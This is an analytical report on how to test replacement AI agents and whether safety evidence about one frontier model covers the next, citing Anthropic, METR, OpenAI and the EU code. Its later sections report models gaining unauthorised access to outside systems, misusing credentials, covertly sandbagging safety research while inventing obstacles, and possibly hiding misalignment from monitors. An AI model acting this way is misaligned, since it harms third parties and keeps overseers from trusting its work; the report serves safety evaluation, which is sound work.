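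The hardest problem is finding a defensible value for $c$ or for the probability of a bad update, and more mathematics wouldn't solve it. VentureBeat's survey of model swaps is too coarse to supply either. A provider or software vendor that runs the same kind of agent for hundreds of customers could measure how often updates raised the failure rate, and by how much. A company with one invoice agent and a few past updates has to choose these numbers largely by judgement, so it should at least repeat the calculation with less favourable values.

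## How much testing does a replacement need before it takes over?

The amount of testing depends mostly on how rarely the old version failed. If an agent fails 5% of its tasks, about 340 tasks per version are enough to notice that a replacement fails twice as often. If it fails once in 1,000 tasks, the same comparison takes about 18,500 per version. A company can reduce these numbers by giving both versions the same tasks or by stopping the test as soon as the result is clear.

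### Ways to compare two versions

A regression suite is a fixed set of tasks with known correct results, which engineers rerun after a change. Zhou recommends building it from a product's core workflows and past failures. The invoice company could use 500 old invoices, including duplicates and invoices in foreign currencies. The suite would quickly show whether a new agent had lost an ability that somebody had thought to test.

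*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports the results of such tests on several Claude models. Database and login functions stayed stable, but Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt required Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data that could cause errors in the software reading it. The study was small and manual. One function passed every test one day and failed one test the next day, which the paper attributes to an unannounced change, though ordinary variation between runs could also explain it.

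*CASPER* (2026) looks for losses like these by judging regressions across groups of related cases, because a single failure may be noise and an average is too coarse. Engineers can save money by running only part of a test suite, but they need a way to choose the tasks. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) uses past runs to choose them, and warns that those runs may be a poor guide after the harness changes.

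Some automated tests replace the model with prepared answers. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to get the same behaviour every time. The method suits changes to the harness but can't test a new model, because the model never runs.

In **replay**, engineers give the new version an old task from the logs of real work and answer each of its tool calls with the response recorded at the time. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes replaying past investigations this way and comparing the new model's inferences and verdicts with the old ones. The invoice company could replay months of invoices quickly without making any payments.

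The method fails when the new agent takes a different step from the old one. If the old agent began by looking up the purchase order and the new one begins by searching for the supplier's earlier invoices, the log contains no response to that search.

*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how often this happens by interrupting coding agents partway through a task, rebuilding their working environment, and letting either the same model or a different one continue. When a different model took over 30% of the way through, 74% to 77% of runs departed from the log at the next action, compared with 6% to 35% when the same model continued. Only 3% to 8% of the remaining logged steps were still valid for the new model. Predictions from the logs were wrong in all five cases where a success was at stake.

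Five cases is a very small sample, and the models solved at most 3% of their tasks before any switch. An invoice agent with a fixed routine would probably depart from its log less often than a coding agent. A company can also avoid the problem by testing the replacement in a sandbox, meaning a working copy of the order database and a simulated bank that can respond to any request. Gonuguntla's rebuilt environments gave matching return codes for 99.99% of 11,702 repeated actions, so sandboxes are practical for at least some software tasks.

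In **parallel running**, or shadow mode, the new version receives a copy of each live task but can't act on it. The old agent still makes the payments, and the new agent's proposed payments are only saved to a file. This tests the new version on the current mix of work, including suppliers who don't appear in any log. It can't show what the new agent's actions would have led to, such as the bank rejecting a payment.

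If the clerk still checks every payment, each identical payment from the new agent counts as checked too. If the old agent already works without a clerk, its record is still useful. The new agent can fail only where the old one fails as well or where the two disagree, so

$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} + P(\text{disagree})$$

Suppose the old and new agents prepare identical payments for 3,000 invoices. By the rule of three, their disagreement rate is at most 1 in 1,000. If the old agent's record supports a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000, the new agent's failure rate is at most 2 in 1,000. The first two limits each have 95% confidence, so the third has at least 90%.

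In a **limited release**, the new version does real work for a small share of the traffic. The test shows the real consequences of the new version's actions, but Oracle points out that some users may get the worse version. It can also be slow. If the new agent handled 5% of the invoice company's 250 invoices a week, it would take more than four years to process 3,000. The company also learns only about what it measures, as OpenAI found when its trial users seemed to like the sycophantic GPT-4o.

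### Counting only the disagreements

When both versions attempt the same tasks, the ones they both pass or both fail don't help to show which is better. In the earlier 500-task example, the new model lost 20 tasks and gained 35. If the models were equally good, each of the 55 disagreements would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least this uneven is

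$$2\sum_{k=0}^{20}\binom{55}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{55} \approx 0.06$$

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. The improvement just misses the usual 5% standard for significance. The test's original approximate formula gives a p-value of about 0.04, so the choice of formula can determine whether a borderline result counts as significant.

If 80% and 83% were scores on two separate sets of tasks, the p-value would be about 0.22. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of models and found that pairing cut the number of tasks needed by a median factor of 2.15. In *Your Model Is a Dependency*, Soto Valero (2026) recommends paired tests before every model upgrade.

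In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use a one-sided version that raises an alarm only when losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain. With 55 disagreements, it would take 35 losses to raise the alarm. On large benchmarks, their method can distinguish a 0.3% fall in accuracy from chance. They also recommend dropping tasks that are unlikely to flip, which let them cut one benchmark almost in half. This reduces the testing needed for a comparison, but the remaining tasks no longer represent normal work, so a company can't use them to estimate a failure rate.

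Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, recommends Bayesian methods, which, unlike p-values, can give the probability that the new version is worse. If we start by treating every possible share of losses among the disagreements as equally likely, then 20 losses and 35 gains leave about a 2% probability that the new version is worse on tasks like these.

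### "No significant difference" can mean too little testing

Suppose a company tests both versions on the same 50 tasks. The new version fails three tasks that the old one passed, and passes one that the old one failed. It scored 4 points lower, but the difference is not statistically significant (McNemar's test, p = 0.63). With so few tasks, the true loss could be around 10 points. If the company treats "no significant difference" as a pass, a worse version is more likely to pass when it is tested on fewer tasks.

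A non-inferiority test, like the one for Fibresolve, requires the new version's results to rule out a loss larger than the margin. With a margin of 2 points, the version tested on 50 tasks fails. The one tested on 500 passes, because the lower 95% limit on its change in score is a gain of about half a point. The two-sided test found no significant difference in either comparison.

The company should choose the non-inferiority margin before it sees the results. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) set its 2-point margin in advance. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) acknowledges that it chose its 3-point margin afterwards. Two of its tests narrowly failed, with p-values of 0.051, and would have passed with a slightly wider margin.

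For the invoice agent, a 2-point margin would allow 20 extra wrong payments per 1,000. A margin of 0.1 points would be more suitable, but the company would need about 3,000 invoices to show that the new agent was within that margin, even if the two agents never disagreed.

### The problem of rare failures

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, gives a standard formula for the number of tasks each version needs when the two are tested separately. If the old version's failure rate is $p_1$ and the new one's is $p_2$, the number is

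$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

For a one-sided 5% test, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645. For 80% power, which means detecting a real rise four times out of five, $z_\beta$ is 0.84. The table applies the formula to a failure rate that doubles.

| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Tasks per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 155 |
| 5% | 10% | 340 |
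| 1% | 2% | 1,800 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 18,500 |

At 50 invoices each working day, the invoice company would need about a year and a half to process 18,500. Three of the four model snapshots listed earlier lasted less time than that. Testing both versions on the same invoices could cut the number needed to about a third if the new version failed wherever the old one did, but would barely reduce it if they failed on different invoices.

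Testing the new version against a fixed limit takes fewer tasks than comparing its error rate with the old version's when both rates are uncertain. About 3,000 tasks without an error are enough to support a limit of 1 error in 1,000, and fewer are needed if the company also uses evidence from the old version. But a good agent can easily fail this test. An agent that makes an error on 1 invoice in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 invoices without one.

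### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

If engineers check an ordinary test every day and stop as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, they will get too many false alarms, because each check is another chance for an unlucky result. A sequential test is designed to account for repeated checks. The best-known one, the statistician Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, keeps a running score.

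Suppose a 90% success rate is acceptable and 80% is not. Each success adds $\ln(0.8/0.9) = -0.118$ to the score, and each failure adds $\ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.693$. The new version passes when the score reaches −2.25 and fails when it reaches 2.89. These limits keep the chance of rejecting a 90% version to about 5% and the chance of accepting an 80% version to about 10%.

Twenty successes in a row are enough to pass, and five failures in a row are enough to fail. The test takes about 54 tasks on average at either success rate, compared with about 100 for a fixed-size test. Bhardwaj uses the same example but reports an average of 34 for the 80% version, which doesn't match his formula.

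The saving is similar for rare failures. With the error rates used in the table, a fixed-size test of the new version alone takes about 8,000 tasks to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 2 in 1,000. A sequential test takes 4,400 to 4,900 on average.

Bhardwaj's AgentAssay is a testing tool that uses sequential tests. It can return "inconclusive" as well as "pass" or "fail", and a person reviews the inconclusive cases. If the required success rate is 85%, then 45 successes in 50 runs are inconclusive because the confidence interval, 79% to 96%, includes 85%. With 180 successes in 200 runs, the agent just passes.

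The tool also summarises each run in a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers, including which tools the agent used, how many steps it took and what the run cost. If the average fingerprint changes, the agent is working differently, even if it still succeeds.

Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials with five models on shopping, customer support and coding tasks, at a total cost of $227. One experiment compared the cost of different testing methods.

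| Method | Average trials | Saving | Changes in behaviour detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size | 100 | None | 0% |
| Sequential | 22 | 78% | 0% |
| Sequential with fingerprints | 20 | 80% | 86% |
| Full system, using stored runs | 0 | 100% | 94% |

These results are weaker than they look. Every trial in the comparison passed, so the first two methods had no fall in the success rate to detect. That is presumably also why the sequential test always stopped after 22 trials. The fingerprints detected changes, but these may have been harmless. Four of the five models averaged only 106 to 142 tokens per trial, far fewer than most real agent tasks require.

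The 100% saving is misleading for a replacement because, as Bhardwaj acknowledges, a new version has no stored runs, so the company must run it. Stored runs of the old version can still serve as the baseline, which halves the number of new runs. Experiments with deliberately introduced regressions are still to come.

### Checking the steps as well as the result

An agent can get the right result in the wrong way. The invoice agent might pay the correct amount without checking the purchase order, and nobody would notice until a fraudster billed the company for something it never ordered. Process-level tests therefore check the agent's steps. Across the two skills that Vo and colleagues studied, 175 of 240 runs produced correct final numbers, but 162 of those failed at least one other check. *BTS-AgentBench* (2026), which builds agent tests from recorded telemetry, reports that 123 of 216 failed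 runs had passed the final-answer check.

Detailed tests can become outdated. If a test requires a €1,000 invoice to convert to $1,080, a good agent will fail it once the exchange rate changes. Vo and colleagues avoided this by writing placeholders instead of fixed figures. When a test runs, a separate script fetches the current data and calculates what the agent should have found. The team could then reuse one set of checks per skill for every combination of model, harness and instructions.

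They later simulated what would have happened with fixed figures. For the skill that measured productivity, at least one expected value would have been outside its tolerance in 80 of 120 runs. For the revenue skill, the fixed figures would have remained accurate enough.

Even with placeholders, the data can change between the agent's run and the check, and somebody still has to rewrite a test when the company changes its rules. One archived result contained six outdated checks that the researchers had to remove. They compared fixed configurations, so they haven't shown how well the tests last through real upgrades.

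### Failures that nobody expected

A test suite covers only what somebody thought to check. tianpan.co's *The Model Upgrade That Broke Nothing the Tests Could See* (2026) describes an apparently hypothetical team whose new model passes all 340 tests on Tuesday and causes customer complaints by Thursday. The sycophantic GPT-4o and Claude Code's length limit passed real tests in much the same way.

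Engineers can look for gaps in their tests by planting faults. In *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026), one AI agent writes tests from a specification, and another revises a prompt until it passes the visible tests. Hidden tests then show whether the prompt works more generally. A third agent plants faults in the finished prompt, such as permission to skip an identity check, to see whether the visible tests catch them. In the first versions, the tests sometimes missed two planted faults that made the agent invent numbers or skip a required procedure.

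Rehan also measured how much old behaviour survived a change to the specification. The agent revising the prompt saw only the new tests. Rehan then ran held-out tests of behaviour that should have stayed the same, and the new versions passed 97.2% of them on average. This average covers only the 7 of 12 attempts in which the new prompt passed all its visible tests. The result is also weak evidence about model replacements, because the model stayed the same.

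People often recommend adding a permanent test after every unexpected failure. Under Rehan's method for products in use, hidden tests that fail join the visible suite. This is a good rule because it makes an old mistake much less likely to return unnoticed, but it can't prevent the first occurrence. Each test also needs more than one run. If a fault appears in one run out of ten, engineers need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Rehan recommends 50 runs without a failure for high-risk behaviour, which by the rule of three still allows a failure rate of up to 6%.

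As incidents accumulate, the suite also becomes less like normal work. It fills with cases that earlier versions got wrong, so its pass rate doesn't show how often the new agent would fail on ordinary invoices. Engineers may also adjust the prompt until it handles those cases and little else. The invoice company would therefore need a separate random sample of recent invoices that its engineers never use to make adjustments.

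## Can safety evidence about one frontier model cover the next?

Safety evidence about one frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence, can only partly cover the next, and mostly when the two are similar in training and ability. Regression tests show whether a replacement still does its job, but a company also needs to know whether the model might act against it, for instance by hiding mistakes or using a bank login for something nobody requested. Few companies can investigate this themselves, so they rely on the developer, who bases part of the case that a new model is safe on how earlier models behaved.

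### The continuity argument

Anthropic has made this argument in a series of risk reports. Its earlier models did a vast amount of work, some of it in sensitive settings, without any sign that they were pursuing harmful goals of their own. If they had had such goals, Anthropic or its users would probably have noticed. The new model came from a similar process, so it probably has no such goals either.

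Two steps in this argument are uncertain, and a small calculation shows how much each one matters. Let $m$ be the initial probability that the old model is dangerously misaligned, meaning that it has goals that could lead it to do serious harm. Let $d$ be the probability that a misaligned model would have revealed itself by now. If nobody has seen a warning sign, the probability that the old model is misaligned falls to

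$$\frac{m(1-d)}{m(1-d) + (1-m)}$$

With $m = 0.1$ and $d = 0.9$, the probability that the old model is misaligned falls from 10% to 1.1%. The new model has some chance of sharing its predecessor's character. If it doesn't, the old record is irrelevant and the new model's probability of being misaligned is back at 10%. The table gives the overall probability that the new model is misaligned.

| Chance that a misaligned old model would have revealed itself | New model 90% likely to be similar | New model 50% likely to be similar |
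|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 5.7% | 7.6% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 9.5% |

These numbers are only an illustration. Anthropic gives none because its staff could not agree on a precise estimate of the risk. But the bottom row shows that similarity between the models provides almost no evidence of safety if a misaligned predecessor would have appeared safe anyway.

### Conditions for covering a later model

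In its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as tampering with safety research or planting a weakness in important code. It judged this risk "very low but not negligible". The report also lists circumstances that would cast doubt on whether this conclusion applies to a later model. The table shows some of them, with Anthropic's findings for the next model, Opus 4.1.

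| Condition | What would cast doubt on it | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has audited the new model's alignment | Wide use of a newly fine-tuned model without an audit | Lighter audit, no major new concerns |
| No large gain in reasoning | A gain worth three months of progress at the early-2025 pace | Moderate gain in agent tasks, none on a sabotage test |
| Progress is gradual | Five times as much reinforcement learning, or a gain equal to five times the computing power in earlier training | Moderate improvement |
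| Staff can see what the model does | Fewer than 25 technical staff with a meaningful view of a risky use | Same oversight as Opus 4 |

An alignment audit is a search for harmful tendencies, partly by putting a model in simulated situations where it could misbehave. Anthropic requires one after almost any fine-tuning because even a little can change how a model behaves. The exception is a "patch" that uses less than 5% of the original fine-tuning computation and that Anthropic doesn't expect to affect alignment.

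Opus 4.1 met all the conditions. Anthropic expected the way it built the model to preserve most of Opus 4's behaviour, so it considered a light audit sufficient. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not qualify because both showed more evaluation awareness (the ability to recognise a test), and Sonnet 4.5 was also more capable. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real work, so a clean audit of either model would have been weaker evidence of safety than one of Opus 4.

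METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was low and that the report covered Opus 4.1. Its judgement about Opus 4.1 relied on details that Anthropic removed from the public version, so other readers can't check how similar the two models were.

The pilot report also shows why safety evidence about one model may not hold for a similar one. Anthropic compared Opus 4 with its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, on a test in which a model tries to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Opus 4 did better than Sonnet 3.7 when it had a private place to reason, but worse when the monitor could read its reasoning. The models' ability to deceive differed in these ways even though Anthropic considered them close enough to learn about one from the other.

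### Larger steps between models

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, has a section on the continuity argument and states the argument's limits. The argument applies only if Anthropic has experience with a predecessor that had similar training, was not dramatically less capable, and showed no significant warning signs even though many people were looking for them. Anthropic therefore can't use it to declare all its future models safe.

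Anthropic also uses evidence from earlier models to support its tests of Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 was poor at scheming subtly even when testers tried to make it do so, which suggests that Opus 4.6 probably couldn't deceive them consistently. Earlier models also behaved much the same after release as they had in tests. If Anthropic's training produced models that behave well only during tests, their behaviour should have changed in real use. This inference is reasonable, but it would miss a model that kept faking good behaviour for months after release. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility but considers it very unlikely.

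In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR accepts the overall risk rating of "very low but not negligible" but thinks Opus 4.5 and 4.6 plausibly differ too much to draw strong conclusions about one from the other. METR had confidential information about the changes in training and had tested the models' abilities itself. It classed the issue as minor because the case for the rating had other support.

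METR also wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Part of its confidence therefore came from the new model's own record, which a developer doesn't have when deciding whether to release the model.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group of customers access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better at software engineering and cybersecurity than Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gives the continuity argument less weight than before because this gap in capability was bigger than those between previous releases. Anthropic still thought the argument provided some evidence, since it saw more continuity in the parts of development that matter most for alignment.

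Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far, yet rated its risk higher than that of earlier models. Both can be true because risk depends on what a model can do as well as what it tends to do. If a new model attempts something harmful half as often as the old one but is four times as likely to succeed, the risk doubles. So even perfect evidence that two models have the same character would not show that they are equally safe.

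The update has no table of conditions for later models. Anthropic wrote only that it would probably repeat its analysis for any training run that could plausibly change the result. This is more flexible than the pilot report's thresholds, but outsiders can't use it to predict when a new analysis is due.

### Good behaviour under supervision

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected to using continuity with earlier models as safety evidence for Mythos Preview. He argued that Opus 4.6 would not have tried anything seriously harmful because it would have known it would fail. If so, its good behaviour is poor evidence about a more capable model with a better chance of success. He also thought Anthropic was too quick to assume that one model's properties carry over to the next.

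In the calculation above, this objection is about $d$. A misaligned model reveals itself only if it tries something and somebody notices, so

$$d = P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{somebody notices} \mid \text{tries})$$

Suppose monitoring would expose 95% of misaligned models that tried something, but a misaligned model has only a 10% chance of trying because it expects to fail. Then $d$ is 9.5%, which is about the bottom row of the table. Better monitoring could even make the record less informative, if it deters the model from trying. Ariane 4's record had a similar problem, because its flights never included the conditions that exposed the fault. If the old model never had a realistic chance of getting away with serious harm, a million more clean tasks wouldn't show what it would do if it had that chance.

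Anthropic had anticipated this possibility in the Opus 4.6 report. It argued that a model is unlikely to go straight from having no harmful goals to hiding them perfectly, because less capable or less careful versions would make mistakes that somebody would notice. This argument is fairly convincing for complicated schemes, which current models find hard to carry out without writing down their reasoning, but less so for simple restraint, which takes little planning. In its review of the pilot report, METR similarly warned that Opus 4 could in theory do significant "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious, though METR considered this unlikely.

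The objection applies to hidden goals, but much less to bad habits that models don't try to hide. Such habits seem to have carried over from one model to the next. Opus 4.6 occasionally used login credentials in ways its users had not intended, and Mythos Preview sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles. A later model, Mythos 5, did the same when the UK's AI Security Institute tested its hacking skills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off.

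The invoice agent's record has the weakness that Mowshowitz describes. All 3,000 payments went through a clerk who could have stopped a suspicious one. They are good evidence about honest mistakes, which an agent makes whether or not anyone is checking, but much weaker evidence about what the agent would do if it had a reason to misuse the account and nobody was checking.

### Incidents that nobody noticed

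The argument also works only if somebody notices when a model misbehaves. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

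The search missed a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates it to January 2026 and attributes it to an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. So the company didn't know about this incident when it published its reports on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which both relied partly on a lack of warning signs.

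A letter from US Rep. Casar's office criticises the delay, noting that Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure and that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The letter also quotes Anthropic's description of how Mythos 5 correctly concluded that an action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation".

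These cases are weak evidence of harmful goals, since the models had been told that nothing was real, but stronger evidence that serious events could go unnoticed for months, which lowers $d$. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, which restores some confidence in the older record. However, the company used Claude to review the transcripts that its first scan had flagged, so the result depends partly on trusting one of the models in question.

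Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. It still includes the continuity argument, now as one of four reasons to doubt that these models are misaligned across a wide range of situations. The forum post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that this reasoning also depends on the models being unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to intentionally undermine oversight. Otherwise, the absence of warning signs in earlier models would mean little. Anthropic also lists as a limitation of the report that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

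Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz accepts that widespread hidden misalignment is very unlikely, provided Model 2 resembles other Claude models. He is less sure that Anthropic would notice if its models misbehaved, given how long it took to find the incidents.

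Outside scrutiny of the August report was also lighter than it was for Opus 4.6, when METR read an unredacted report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR expects different terms in future.

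Between these large reports, Anthropic often assesses a model by comparing it with an earlier one. In the system card released with Claude Opus 5, Anthropic rated the model's alignment risk as very low. It reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which already had that rating, and showed no new concerning traits. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic instead rated the risk as low because of the uncertainty described in the August report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls the corresponding part of November's system card an update "as a Delta", meaning a change from the previous assessment.

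Comparing a new model with one that has already had a full assessment saves work, and it is reasonable when the new model is less capable. But a mistake in the original assessment can affect every comparison that relies on it. Small increases in risk can also accumulate if each model is compared only with the one before, as they can under the American rule for changes to nuclear plants.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

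OpenAI's models provide a test of how well behaviour carries over. One evaluation measured how often a model went beyond the target it had permission to act on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and the newer GPT-6 Astra in 0%. Anyone who had relied on Sol's record would have expected far worse behaviour from Astra. (By the rule of three, Astra's true rate could still be slightly above zero.)

Astra was worse on another measure. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its staff had seen Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. The company then gave Astra matched coding tasks, describing them either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the tasks were described as capability research and about 10%, more than a third fewer, when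 they were described as safety research. Sol showed essentially no gap.

Astra did not tell its users that it was doing less, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work, which included teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but the company did not find the exact cause.

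This doesn't refute Anthropic's argument, which concerns more severe misalignment and requires a closer resemblance between models. But quietly doing poor work on safety research is the first route to catastrophe that Anthropic analyses in its reports, and Astra showed a mild form of it, while its predecessor did not. Anthropic had itself proposed, in the pilot report, comparing a model's performance on the same tasks with and without a safety label. It tried this on a small scale with Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but had no test sensitive enough to find subtle differences.

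The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was a smaller step, at least by its number. OpenAI planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks, the kind of behaviour on which GPT-6 Astra had scored well. The two reports may not describe the same measurement. Still, OpenAI stopped the release because of tests on the new model itself, and GPT-6 Astra's good score would have been a poor reason to skip them. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

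### "Similarly safe or safer"

The European Union has made a version of the continuity argument a formal test. Developers can voluntarily follow its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most powerful models. These duties concern systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control over a model, and are separate from the Act's rules on substantial modification of high-risk systems.

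Under the code, a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model with respect to one systemic risk if it meets these conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause that harm.
2. The new model scores no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
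3. The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could reasonably increase the risk, and has no other grounds to expect an increase.

The reference model must have gone through the code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code was published. The developer must also know the reference model well, have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable, and allow a margin for measurement errors and missing information. If the new model qualifies, the developer must still do its own assessment but can skip the independent outside evaluation that the code normally requires for that risk.

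A claim that one model is no worse than another requires a stated level of confidence, whereas the code's test relies on the developer's judgement and a few benchmark scores. The test's second condition is hard for a model that advances the frontier to meet, because such a model usually scores higher. The test is better suited to smaller or cheaper models. Anthropic's reasoning about Opus 5 has much the same form as the test.

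The code is weaker at detecting changes in behaviour. The quick benchmarks may measure only what a model can do, and the third condition covers only differences the developer knows about or has reason to suspect. If retraining left a model's abilities unchanged but made it secretly put less effort into safety research, the new version could meet all three conditions until someone ran a comparison that revealed the difference.

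### What triggers a new assessment?

The main laboratories' own safety frameworks also set out when they must reassess their models. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a comprehensive assessment when a model had four times the effective computing power of the last one assessed, or after six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. The current policy relies mainly on a calendar. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, explains that the company expects to issue such a report every three to six months, covering all its models, including those it uses only internally. The company also publishes a system card with each release.

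OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) rely more on changes in capability.

| Developer | New model | Update to an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | System card at release, then the next periodic report | Periodic report, or sooner if new training could plausibly change the rating |
| OpenAI | Assessment of every frontier model it plans to release | When capability rises unexpectedly, or a change in how people can use the model makes the old assessment inapplicable |
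| Google DeepMind | Assessment before the first external release | When the update has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better |

Capability triggers make sense for dangers such as biological weapons, where the main question is whether a model knows enough to help. They are less suited to alignment, because fine-tuning can change a model's alignment without making it more capable. For example, an update that made a model quietly do less on safety research would tend to lower its scores, so a trigger that responds only to higher scores would miss it. The pilot report's rule that almost any fine-tuning calls for at least a light audit handles such changes better, though it means more work.

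## How could an agent be recertified without starting again?

A company can keep part of an agent's approval if it knows which components each piece of evidence depends on. To recertify the agent, meaning to formally renew its approval after a change, the company then has to replace only the evidence that the change affects. This works well for changes to payment limits and for new tools. A new model invalidates nearly all the evidence about the agent's decisions, but the company still has thousands of tasks from the old record whose correct answers somebody has checked.

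### Autonomy certificates

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose a digital certificate that sets the highest level of autonomy an agent may have. They define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The clerk who signs off the invoice agent's payments is an approver. If the company removes that step, the clerk becomes an observer, who can read the logs and switch the agent off but can't otherwise intervene.

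To get a certificate, a developer gives an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent operates at the claimed level and no higher. The outside body then runs its own private tests. The certificate covers one set of technical specifications, such as the model, prompts and tools, in one environment. Changing any of these can invalidate it, and the developer must then repeat the procedure with the updated agent. The review may be faster if the update is minor and the reviewers approved the previous case.

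The proposal doesn't define "minor" or specify what the agent may do between losing one certificate and getting the next. It also certifies how much an agent involves its user, not how often it makes mistakes. A new model could make ten times as many errors without changing the clerk's role, and the agent would still operate at its certified level.

Feng and colleagues partly address this with "assisted evaluations", in which evaluators run the agent alone, then increase the user's help until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. A less reliable model would need more help and so get a lower level. But OSWorld, one of the benchmarks they mention, has 369 tasks, so by the rule of three, even a perfect score would only support a failure rate below about 0.8%, eight times the invoice company's limit.

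### Approving the parts separately

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2015 Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed "dynamic" safety cases, which engineers continue to update while the system is in use. The engineers link each claim to its evidence and to the conditions under which that evidence holds, and monitoring software flags the claim when a condition changes.

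For the invoice agent, the claim that the bank interface blocks payments above $5,000 depends on the interface's code. The claim that the agent rarely misreads an invoice depends on the model, the prompt and the mix of invoices. Replacing the model would therefore flag the claim about misreading but not the one about the payment limit.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists several obstacles to doing this for frontier models, including too much operational data, the difficulty of automatically revising an argument when a model's behaviour changes, and the lack of common standards. A company with one agent and six claims could track the links in a spreadsheet. But a flag only shows that evidence is out of date, so the company must still decide how much weight to give it.

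Aircraft makers have a related method for computers that run several programs on shared hardware. Under DO-297, guidance RTCA published in 2005, a manufacturer can have the hardware accepted, then each program, then the combination, then the installation in the aircraft. If one program changes, the manufacturer repeats the acceptance work for that program and its interaction with the rest, but keeps the credit for programs the change can't affect. It can also reuse an accepted program in another aircraft if the original conditions still apply.

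Modular approval depends on partitioning between the programs. An agent can have partitions around its model but not inside it. The bank interface can be a separate module because it blocks a $6,000 payment whichever model the agent uses. Reading domestic invoices and reading foreign ones can't be separate modules if the same model does both.

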